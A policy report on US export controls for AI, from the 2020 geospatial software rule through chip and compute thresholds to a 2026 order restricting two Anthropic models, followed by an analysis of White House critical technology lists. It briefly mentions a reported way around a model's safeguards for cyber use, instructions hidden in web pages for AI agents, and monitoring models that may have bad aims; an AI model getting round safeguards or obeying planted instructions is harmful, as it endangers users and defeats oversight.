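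The first control came on 6 January 2020. Crowell & Moring's *What In House Counsel Need To Know About New Export Control* describes it as the bureau's first restriction on an emerging technology. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), required a licence for every country except Canada, but it covered very little. A program had to train a deep neural network to analyse satellite images or similar data, and it had to do all of the following:

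- let the user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface, in order to collect examples with and without the object
- adjust the examples of the object to a standard scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on both sets of examples
- use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern

The control applied only to programs with all four features. It would apparently not have covered a program run by typed commands instead of a graphical interface, a program for analysing ordinary photographs, or a general-purpose tool for training neural networks.

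The control was also temporary. The bureau placed the software in a holding class created in 2012 for items awaiting a permanent classification. An item stays there for a year, and the bureau can extend this twice if the United States has proposed the same control to its partners. The United States had proposed this one to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) therefore extended the control for the second time, until 6 January 2023. Any further extension required a special decision by the head of the bureau.

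After more than three years, the eleven AI entries had led to one temporary control on one kind of software. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had by then complained about the unfinished list, but the delay may also show that the Act's tests worked as Congress intended. Chinese laboratories were already strong in deep learning, much of the best software was free to download, and the bureau had promised in 2018 not to extend its powers to published basic research. Few of the listed techniques could therefore have passed a serious test of whether a control would limit their spread.

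### Chips instead of techniques

The bureau then changed its approach. On 7 October 2022 it introduced controls on advanced computing chips, the machines that make them, and items for supercomputers, according to the National Law Review. The rules mainly concern China, and they identify chips by numerical specifications rather than by use.

The main number is "total processing performance". To calculate it, one takes the trillions of operations that a chip can perform each second and multiplies them by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

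312 × 16 = 4,992.

The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with the same processing performance. It exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence.

The bureau closed this gap a year later by dropping the condition about data exchange, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to bring a chip under the controls. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine. The stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) was to restrict China's access to "critical technologies" for modernising its armed forces.

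In December 2024 the bureau acted to restrict China's ability to make its own chips. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), the bureau added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), it extended its control over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. A month later, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it told chip factories to check more carefully who they were working for.

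The bureau never published a comparison of the two approaches, but controlling chips has fairly clear advantages. Once researchers have published a technique, anyone can use it for free. The same neural network can detect tumours or tanks, so a licensing officer cannot tell from the technique what a buyer intends. A chip is a physical object that somebody has to manufacture and ship. In 2022, American companies designed nearly all the best AI chips, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, made most of them using American equipment.

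The direction of research also made it easier to choose what to control. GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that a language model could gain many abilities mainly by growing larger, which requires more chips. In 2018 an official who wanted to hold back Chinese AI would have had to guess which of eleven techniques would matter. By 2022 officials no longer had to guess, because all the promising techniques needed the same hardware. China had meanwhile tried controlling specific techniques, adding named AI techniques to its own export catalogue in 2020.

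Measuring hardware has its own weaknesses. Companies have a reason to design products just below a numerical threshold, as the A800 shows, and the threshold needs constant revision as chips improve. The Pentagon's old list had the same problem, but this time the bureau did revise its numbers.

### Ten to the twenty-sixth operations

The next step was to measure the computation that goes into a model. A common estimate for a language model is

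C = 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N the number of adjustable values in the model (its "parameters" or "weights"), and D the number of word fragments in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion fragments, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 set a reporting requirement for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times as many as were used to train GPT-3. In January 2025 the bureau used the same number for an export control. The rule required licences worldwide for advanced chips and, for the first time, covered the weights of "closed" models, which their developers keep private (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run a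 copy of the model. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the rule was meant to keep the technology from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies with adequate safeguards. An earlier scheme of this kind allowed data centres abroad to receive chips more quickly if the bureau had approved them in advance (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

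Thirty thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would take a little over three months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Only a handful of companies could afford this in early 2025. The threshold was attractive partly because the rule would not affect universities and small firms. A developer also knows before training starts roughly how much computation a model will need, but nobody can be sure of the model's abilities until training is finished.

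But computation is only a rough guide to ability. In December 2024, weeks before the bureau issued its rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with leading American ones. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, and the rule exempted published weights. As methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given ability, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models.

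Most companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but that same month, under President Trump, the bureau announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies. The bureau formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, only on 19 November 2026. The 10²⁶ threshold therefore stayed in the regulations for a year and a half without any practical effect.

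Computation thresholds have lasted longer in the rules on outward investment. Under a Treasury Department rule that took effect on 2 January 2025, Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. For systems trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the limit is 10²⁴. Above 10²³, investors must notify the Treasury. Some systems for military, intelligence or surveillance purposes fall under the rule however little computation they used. Judged by computation alone, an investment to develop a model like DeepSeek's V3 would be legal but require notification. These thresholds are lower than the export rule's 10²⁶ for model weights, perhaps because the investment rule is aimed at companies that are still behind, while the export rule was meant to protect the leading models.

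### Selling chips to China and renting them out

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule names Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900. The new ceiling is more than four times the 2023 figure of 4,800, and it is so close to the MI325X's score that officials probably chose the products first and then set the number.

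A chip must already be on sale in the United States before it can be exported, and exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The bureau expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

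The November 2026 rule went in the opposite direction and dealt with rented chips. In 2009 the bureau had advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip abroad, for example in Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

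"Large" means a combined score of more than 12 million, or roughly 760 H200 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). Running for a year at 40% of their top speed, these chips would perform just under 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many as training DeepSeek's V3 required. The limit is therefore low enough to matter to a company that wants to train a leading model, but it leaves room for a good deal of ordinary use. The bureau adds up the chips in linked data centres that share work, to stop customers from spreading their work over several sites.

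The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies operating there. The commerce secretary had found an unusually high risk that buyers in these countries would pass chips on, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The bureau issued the rule without asking for comments first. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days before. The scandal involved Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a buyer of its chips, and reports that some of those chips may have reached China.

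### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent the American AI company Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. None of the rules described above explains this order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Both models became available again on 1 July.

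The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence. The bureau had used such letters to stop chip sales to China. It could also rely on the principle that showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country.

It is less clear what the government had controlled. If it was the weights, the order should not have affected ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and users receive only the model's answers. If it was dangerous answers, such as working tools for breaking into computers, a ban on all access was justified only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block them. If it was any use of the model from abroad, the order conflicted with the bureau's long-standing view of remote access. The House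 of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that would let someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow gap, which revealed a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Without published test results, outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, which counts somewhat against its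 side.

The order came ten days after an executive order of 2 June had set a new policy. According to Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the executive order told security agencies to build a secret test of models' hacking abilities and to design a process through which developers could voluntarily submit unreleased models. Section 3(c) states that the executive order authorises no mandatory licensing, and NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers this its most important clause. Lawfare reported that critics had already warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to users whom the government had vetted. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing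 System* (2026) concludes that the process is voluntary in name only.

That conclusion seems right for the summer of 2026. A company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's best models in one evening is unlikely to feel free to decline a request. The shutdown also shows that officials had found another way to decide what to control. They acted on a report of what a particular model could do, rather than naming a technique or counting operations. A model's abilities are closer to the danger that worries officials, since a hacking tool is dangerous however much computation went into it. But companies can't look up an official's judgement of a secret test in advance, as they can with a threshold.

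### Objections from industry and the case for controls

Companies have objected to all of these controls on broadly the same grounds, that foreign customers will buy elsewhere and the United States will lose income and influence. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to about 50% in four years, and called the export controls a failure. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable, because Chinese chipmakers gain customers whenever Nvidia loses them. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the same danger from limits on models, which might slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals sell abroad. OpenAI complied with the government's request over GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

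Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, and Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights could deny access to some of the people best able to fix a dangerous model. Critics also object that the law lets the bureau issue most export rules without consulting the public first. Morrison Foerster adds that the November rule includes "contestable" claims about whether past chip rentals were legal, so companies may face consequences for arrangements they believed were lawful.

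The best evidence that the chip controls work comes from China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The A800 and the data centres in South-East Asia are further evidence, since nobody would go to such trouble for chips that were easy to replace. The bureau says only that the November rule is meant to make it harder for companies in countries of concern to train advanced models. By that standard, a control that adds a year of delay or a large extra cost succeeds even if some chips get through.

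Much of the disagreement is about how long the competition will last. If leadership in AI depends on the next few years, slowing a rival is valuable even if doing so strengthens its chip industry later. If the competition lasts for decades, the harm from that stronger industry could outweigh the benefit of the early delay. The government has acted on both views within a single year, opening the Chinese market to the H200 in January and restricting rented chips in November.

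### Whether the list caused the controls

Four of the eleven AI entries later had some connection with a lasting or formal control, and the other seven had no comparable connection. The geospatial software combined two of the entries, computer vision and deep learning. "AI chipsets" became the centre of American policy in 2022. The November 2026 rule, which took effect exactly eight years after the bureau published its notice, dealt with something like "AI cloud technologies".

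The control on image software has the strongest link to the 2018 notice. When the bureau extended it in 2022, it described its actions as consistent with section 1758. But the original rule of January 2020 mentions neither section 1758 nor the notice, and relies on the holding class from 2012. The software is also so specific that officials probably had a particular product or military use in mind, which they are unlikely to have found from a list entry as broad as "computer vision".

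The evidence suggests that the chip controls had other causes. The January 2026 rule cites sections 1753 and 1754, which contain the general power to control exports, rather than section 1758. Three weeks before the controls of October 2022, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced that the United States would no longer settle for staying a few generations ahead in certain technologies and would seek as large a lead as possible. That change of strategy explains the timing much better than a four-year-old request for comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule on rented chips.

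The list and the chip controls most likely both grew out of the worry about China that DIUx had described early in 2018. If so, the early mention of AI chips was real foresight, because the entry did not cause the controls that later seemed to confirm it. The notice also listed chips last, after expert systems and genetic algorithms, with no sign that officials considered them more important than the other entries.

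## How the White House list divided AI from 2020 to 2026

The White House kept listing techniques while the Commerce Department was moving its export controls from techniques to chips. It published versions of its list of critical and emerging technologies in October 2020, February 2022, February 2024 and August 2026. Large language models grew from a research topic into a mass product during those six years, so the four versions are a good test of how quickly the government updates an official list after a major change.

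### Four versions in six years

The first version of the list is a one-page annex to the White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020). President Trump released the strategy on 15 October 2020, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary Brouillette Applauds National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020). The annex lists 20 areas alphabetically, without subfields. "Artificial intelligence" and "autonomous systems" are separate, consecutive entries.

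The White House wrote in the strategy that leadership in technology "will require forecasting", but the term "artificial intelligence" by itself is not much of a forecast. The strategy also sets three levels of ambition. The United States would lead in the highest-priority areas, work as an equal with its allies in other high-priority areas, and manage the risks in the rest. The annex does not assign the 20 areas to these levels, so readers could not tell which level applied to AI.

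The White House promised to update the list every year, but the next three versions came after gaps of 16, 24 and 30 months. Arnold & Porter's *Biden Administration Updates List of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2022) dates the second version to 8 February 2022. Willrich's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) reports that the fourth is an appendix to a new strategy published on 18 August 2026. The appendix has 14 areas, as Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* correctly reports. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* incorrectly gives 15.

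| Version | Areas | AI subfields | Autonomy subfields | All subfields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 20 | None | None | None |
| February 2022 | 19 | 7 | 4 | 103 |
| February 2024 | 18 | 10 | 6 | About 120 |
| August 2026 | 14 | 12, including autonomy | Merged with AI | 87 |

In 2026 the White House merged AI with autonomy, which had been a separate area. The number of AI subfields rose from seven to ten to twelve, but the last figure includes autonomy. The two areas had 16 subfields between them in 2024, so the combined area has shrunk by a quarter. Its share of all subfields has hardly changed, at 13% in 2024 and 14% in 2026, because the whole list became shorter.

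*Globe*, a Chinese magazine, interprets the cuts as a decision to concentrate limited government resources on a few key technologies. AI companies rely heavily on two of the items cut, data centres and cloud services. Officials probably still considered these important, but private companies were already paying for them, and the 2026 strategy directs agencies to complement private investment rather than compete with it.

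Entries can also leave the list and come back. Post-quantum cryptography, which protects data against future quantum computers, was on the 2022 version, missing in 2024 and back in 2026, although Tom's Hardware describes it as a 2026 addition. Brain-computer interfaces also disappeared in 2024 and returned in 2026. An entry's absence from one version is therefore weak evidence that officials had dismissed it.

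### Every AI subfield

The table lists the AI subfields in the National Science and Technology Council's 2022 and 2024 lists and in the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). Entries in the same row cover roughly the same subject.

| February 2022 | February 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Machine learning | – |
| Deep learning | Deep learning | – |
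| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | – |
| Sensory perception and recognition | Sensory perception and recognition | Perception, recognition, and sensor fusion |
| Planning, reasoning, and decision making | Planning, reasoning, and decision making | Planning, reasoning, and decision-making |
| Next-generation AI | – | Techniques to enable next-generation AI systems, such as continual learning |
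| Safe and/or secure AI | Technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use | Adversarial robustness and AI security |
| – | – | Interpretability and control |
| – | AI assurance and assessment techniques | – |
| – | Foundation models | Foundation models, including large language, multimodal, and world systems |
| – | Generative AI systems, multimodal and large language models | Part of the entry above |
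| – | – | Autonomous agent identification and authentication |
| – | Synthetic data approaches for training, tuning, and testing | – |
| – | – | Multi-agent systems and swarm intelligence |
| – | – | Distributed and privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Separate area | Separate area | Robotics and embodied intelligence |
| – | Separate area | Autonomous command and control |
| Separate area | Separate area | Autonomous systems for surface, air, maritime, space, and cyber domains |

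For the 2022 version, the council's experts spent a year choosing subfields and tried to list "core technologies" rather than applications. The AI entries fit this aim only partly. Three are methods, two are abilities, one is a goal (safety or security), and "next-generation AI" is a placeholder. Any later advance in AI would have satisfied that last entry, so it should not count when scoring the list. It was also too vague to help officials decide what to spend money on.

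The 2022 version, published 20 months after GPT-3, has no entry for language. The Commerce Department's 2018 notice had included natural language processing, so the White House list was a step backwards in this respect.

### What the new entries of 2024 mean

In February 2024 the council replaced the placeholder with specific terms, including "foundation models", "generative AI" and "multimodal" models. The first two overlap heavily, but "foundation model" refers to how developers use a model and "generative AI" to what it produces. ChatGPT fits both terms. A large model that other developers adapt to detect floods, ships or crops in satellite pictures is a foundation model even if it generates nothing, while a small program that can only imitate one person's voice is generative AI but not a foundation model. Multimodal models work with more than one kind of data, such as text and pictures.

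Synthetic data are training examples generated by a program rather than collected from people. For instance, a program can write a million arithmetic problems and calculate the answers, which gives a model many examples to train on without risking anyone's privacy. If another model produced the data, however, the model trained on them may learn its mistakes. Assurance and assessment techniques test whether a system does what its developer claims.

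### What changed in 2026

The 2026 list dropped machine learning, deep learning and reinforcement learning as separate entries. The White House gives no reason, but it probably still considered them important, since foundation models depend on them. By 2026 the three terms covered almost the whole field, so listing them would have done little to help anyone choose among AI technologies. In the 2026 list, "machine learning" appears only in the entry on distributed and privacy-preserving methods. These let several hospitals, for example, train a shared model by exchanging weight updates while each keeps its own patient records.

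"World systems" most likely means world models, which predict how a situation will change. A language model estimates

P(next word | the words so far),

the probability of each possible next word. A world model estimates

P(next state | current state, action).

A world model predicts the results of actions, so a robot with a good one can try out ten ways of picking up a glass inside the model, see which ones break the glass, and use one that doesn't. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, could already turn a written description into a scene that a user could explore for a few minutes.

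The White House put multi-agent systems and swarm intelligence in one entry. Multi-agent systems are groups of agents that divide up a task. For example, one agent writes a program, another tests it and a third checks it for security flaws. Swarm intelligence is an older idea, in which many simple units follow local rules without a central controller. If each drone in a group kept ten metres from its neighbours and matched their direction, the group would fly together. Progress in teams of software agents may have little to do with progress in drone swarms.

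Agent identification became a practical problem once agents could shop and send messages. When an agent places an order, the shop has to know whom the agent is acting for and what that person has allowed. One solution is a digital signature. The owner's bank signs a message stating that the agent may spend up to $100, and the shop checks the signature against the bank's public key before accepting the order.

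Continual learning means that a model keeps learning after its release without losing what it already knows. Developers normally fix a model's weights before release, so the model handles new information only as part of its input. Simply training it further can damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model that scores 90% on task A might score only 60% on it after training on task B. The White House gives continual learning as an example of techniques for "next-generation AI systems", so the 2022 placeholder has returned with some indication of what it might include.

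### The safety entry

In 2022 the safety entry was "safe and/or secure AI". The wording leaves open whether the two words mean the same thing, though safety usually refers to harm that a system causes by accident or through faulty aims, and security to protection against attackers. The council explained in its introduction that it had left out broader objectives such as responsible development because the list was about core technologies.

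By 2024 the list had dropped that explanation, and the entry read "technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use". The new wording was broader and vaguer, since no technology by itself makes people use AI responsibly. The separate entry on assurance was more concrete.

In 2026 the White House replaced both with two technical entries. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to mislead a system, such as a sticker that makes a car misread a road sign, or an instruction hidden in a web page for an AI agent to read. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a neural network, such as which internal signals represent "this user is lying". Safety researchers use "control" to mean measures that prevent harm even if a model has bad aims, such as a second model that monitors the first, but an engineer could read it as ordinary steering.

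The words "safety", "trust" and "responsible" no longer appear among the AI subfields. The change was partly political. In June 2025 the Commerce Department had renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new wording is better for forecasting, because researchers can more easily measure whether a model resists attack than whether people use it responsibly. But the AI entries no longer cover testing in general or questions about use, such as whether an agency should let a model decide who gets a benefit.

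### How late the language models were

Large language models and foundation models were first named on the list in February 2024, 14 months after ChatGPT and 44 months after GPT-3. If the White House had updated the list yearly, as it promised, an update would have come in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT. The slow schedule therefore explains only about four months of the delay. Officials could have named language models in the February 2022 update but did not.

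The 2022 version already included deep learning, and a large language model is a deep learning system, so an agency that followed deep learning should have noticed GPT-3 without a separate entry for it. But the same argument works even better for the 2020 version, because a language model is also a kind of AI. The table shows how the lead time, rounded to whole months, depends on which entry is counted as the first to cover language models.

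| First entry that covers language models | Date | Lead time to GPT-3 | Lead time to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" | October 2020 | −5 months | +25 months |
| "Deep learning" | February 2022 | −20 months | +10 months |
| "Large language models" | February 2024 | −44 months | −14 months |

Broader entries had longer lead times. On the most generous reading, the White House was two years ahead of ChatGPT with its "deep learning" entry, but that entry would have been equally correct if the next breakthrough had come in robots or medical scans. The council evidently thought "deep learning" was not specific enough, since it kept the entry in 2024 and added the new names beside it.

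The defence also has a drawback, because if "deep learning" is credited as a forecast, it has to be measured against its own marker event, the ImageNet contest of autumn 2012. The list added the term in 2022, so its lead time is about minus nine years. Reinforcement learning was added the same year, six years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go.

One entry, "Planning, reasoning, and decision making", has a clearly positive lead time. It was on the list from February 2022. Two years and seven months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that works through a problem at length before answering. The entry is weak evidence of foresight, however, because planning has been a standard heading in AI for decades and was among the Pentagon's seven fields in 1991.

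The 2026 version was quicker to include agents. It came out within months of when agents could often finish a day's software work, although weaker agents had been on sale for more than a year. The new entries cover how agents identify themselves and work in groups, but none of the twelve mentions writing software, which was by then one of agents' most important uses.

### Artificial general intelligence

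The 2026 strategy is also the first of the four documents to mention artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The term appears in the main text, not among the twelve subfields. There, the White House lists AI, biotechnology and quantum technology as areas that could transform national security. It includes AI because "approaching or achieving" general intelligence could bring fundamentally new opportunities and threats.

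The White House does not define the term or give a date or probability, and it describes the timelines as uncertain. The sentence states only what "could" happen, so no outcome would prove it wrong. Japan's twelfth survey, in contrast, asked experts what year they expected a general AI at least as good as human experts.

The White House states its policy more clearly than its forecast. It rejects any halt to technological progress and wants the United States to lead. It accepts that rivals can sometimes gain from mutual restraint, citing biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction in space, but it does not suggest similar restraint for AI.

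A second appendix comes closer to a forecast. It links each of the 14 areas to security needs such as missile defence, and uses parentheses where specific effects are "on the horizon" but have not yet appeared. Only the row for quantum technology has parentheses. The White House therefore treats the main military uses of AI as already visible in 2026, and those of quantum technology as partly still to come.

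### The silence on open-weight models

Neither the twelve subfields nor the rest of the 24-page strategy mentions open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run because their developers publish the weights. Tucker (2026) called this a "glaring omission" in *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military*. According to The Next Web, Tucker argues that the strategy favours a few well-connected companies and their energy-intensive models over cheaper alternatives that researchers increasingly prefer.

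Tucker draws on Schiffer's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026), which argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Chinese models, most of them open, made up 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers had made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures support the view that open models matter a great deal to the competition with China, but they do not show that the White House had decided against open models. The Next Web points out that Schiffer's essay never mentions the strategy.

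There is also a military argument, since a unit whose communications are jammed cannot use a model that runs only on a company's servers but can carry an open one on its own hardware. The Royal Australian Air Force's summary of the critics mentions the risk that focusing on large foundation models could reduce military flexibility. However, research by Jake Steckler of GovAI, cited by The Next Web, found that the best object-detection programs do about 30% worse on field devices than in the laboratory.

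The White House's caveat that the subfields "are not meant to be comprehensive" considerably weakens Tucker's reading. The strategy also promises more detailed plans for the listed technologies, so an AI plan could still deal with open weights. Open weights are a way of releasing a model rather than a kind of model, and the entry on foundation models covers both open and closed ones. None of the three earlier versions mentions open weights either.

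The caveat explains the absence of open models from the appendix better than it explains their absence from the whole strategy. The administration had strongly supported open models a year earlier. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* describes a section of the July 2025 plan on encouraging them, and Semafor described the plan's approach as "more the merrier". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had connected open models with sovereignty, privacy and customisation, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. His office produced the 2026 strategy, so it can't simply have overlooked the subject.

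The most likely explanation is that the administration had not made up its mind. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that, two weeks before the strategy came out, officials told AI companies they were considering whether to extend the government's voluntary vetting of new models to open-weight models, which were then exempt. The industry was divided too. More than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's 24 July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), to ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The Next Web says OpenAI did not sign, but OpenAI and Google are among the signatories of an August version. Anthropic is not, and it has pressed for closer scrutiny of open models.

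The letter concedes the main objection, that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them and can hardly trace or undo what others change. It answers that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar strength, and that closed models can also fail or leak. This argument is reasonable for many models but weaker for one that could help someone make a biological weapon, because an attacker has to succeed only once and defenders may need years to respond. The debate was still open on 4 November 2026, when Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could enforce it.

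### Which entries of 2026 could be scored

Half of the twelve subfields already mattered in August 2026: perception, planning, robotics, foundation models in general, autonomous vehicles and AI security. They will almost certainly still matter in five years, so they should not count for or against the White House's list as a forecast. Autonomous command and control is ambiguous, as the Pentagon's automated sentries were in 1991. The term could describe a computer that suggests orders for an officer to approve or one that issues orders alone.

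The other entries can be scored if someone sets a date and a test in advance. The tests below were written for this report and use August 2031 as the date.

| Entry | Hit by August 2031 if | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World models | Robots in ordinary commercial use learned their tasks mainly inside a world model | Generated scenes that users can explore |
| Agent identification | Most large banks and online shops refuse agents that cannot prove whom they act for | Google and Visa have published schemes since 2025 |
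| Continual learning | A leading model updates its own weights in use and forgets less than 2 percentage points on older tests | Developers normally fix the weights before release |
| Interpretability | In blind trials, teams that can look inside a model find planted flaws much more often than teams that cannot | Three of four teams found the flaw in a trial at Anthropic in 2025 |
| Multi-agent systems | A team of agents regularly beats a single agent that has the same amount of computing | In use, but teams often simply use more computing |
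| Swarm intelligence | An armed force uses at least 100 drones in combat that coordinate without a pilot for each | Small groups in use in Ukraine |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Several organisations train a leading model together without pooling their data | In use for smaller tasks, such as predicting words on phone keyboards |

The thresholds are debatable, but each test has an outcome that would count as a failed forecast. Agent identification is probably the easiest to judge, since a shop either checks an agent's credentials or it doesn't. Interpretability is the hardest, because the result depends on how well the organisers hide the flaw. A government could run such a trial every year under the same rules and publish the results.

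Five hits out of seven would not prove that the White House had chosen well, because AI may advance so fast that most plausible entries succeed. Testing this would require a comparison group of techniques that researchers were discussing in August 2026 but the White House left out, such as AI systems that carry out AI research, programs that combine neural networks with hand-written rules, and language models that draft a whole passage at once instead of word by word. If five of seven unlisted techniques also succeeded, the list would have added nothing. Somebody would have to draw up the comparison group now, because a scorer who picked it in 2031 would already know which techniques had worked.

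## American lists and research money since 2022

In its 2022 and 2024 lists, the White House warned readers not to treat the entries as funding priorities, but in the 2026 list it asked agencies to give every listed area "a dedicated focus" in their research. It specified no amounts, and an agency that already studies AI could comply without shifting any money.

*White House Tweaks List of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (Ambrose, 2024) describes two practical uses of the earlier lists, neither of which involved research money. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the list to define which foreign experts should have an easier path to a visa. The White House also chose some of the listed technologies as a focus for American work in international standards bodies.

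Research money follows a different route. Each year, the White House issues a memorandum on research priorities to guide agencies' proposals. Agencies send those proposals to the White House, the president sends a combined request to Congress, and Congress decides how much money to provide. A list may influence people at each step, but it doesn't determine what they decide.

### Ten focus areas and a new directorate

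In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress tied a list of ten "key technology focus areas" much more closely to funding. The list starts with AI, machine learning and autonomy, and also includes quantum technology, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, biotechnology and communications.

The technology directorate of the National Science Foundation, the agency that funds much of the country's university research outside medicine, must follow this list. According to AIP's *CHIPS and Science Act Enshrines Policy for New NSF Technology Directorate* (2022), the act sets the directorate's mission and priority areas and authorises programmes for commercialising research, developing regional industries and training workers. The foundation must review the areas every year and may list at most ten, so it cannot keep adding entries as the compilers of the White House list could. The act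 also authorises fellowships and scholarships specifically in these areas but sets no amount for AI alone.

An authorisation is roughly a spending target, and Congress has to pass a separate appropriation before an agency can spend the money. Lewis-Burke, a firm that follows research policy for universities, noted that the act appropriated $54 billion, mainly for the semiconductor industry. It authorised about $102 billion more for research agencies and other programmes but did not appropriate it.

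The table shows what happened to the technology directorate, in millions of dollars. Fiscal years start on 1 October of the year before.

| Fiscal year | Authorised | Provided | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,500 | About 880 | 59% |
| 2024 | 3,350 | 618 | 18% |
| 2025 | 3,550 | 618 | 17% |
| 2026 | 3,800 | No separate amount | – |

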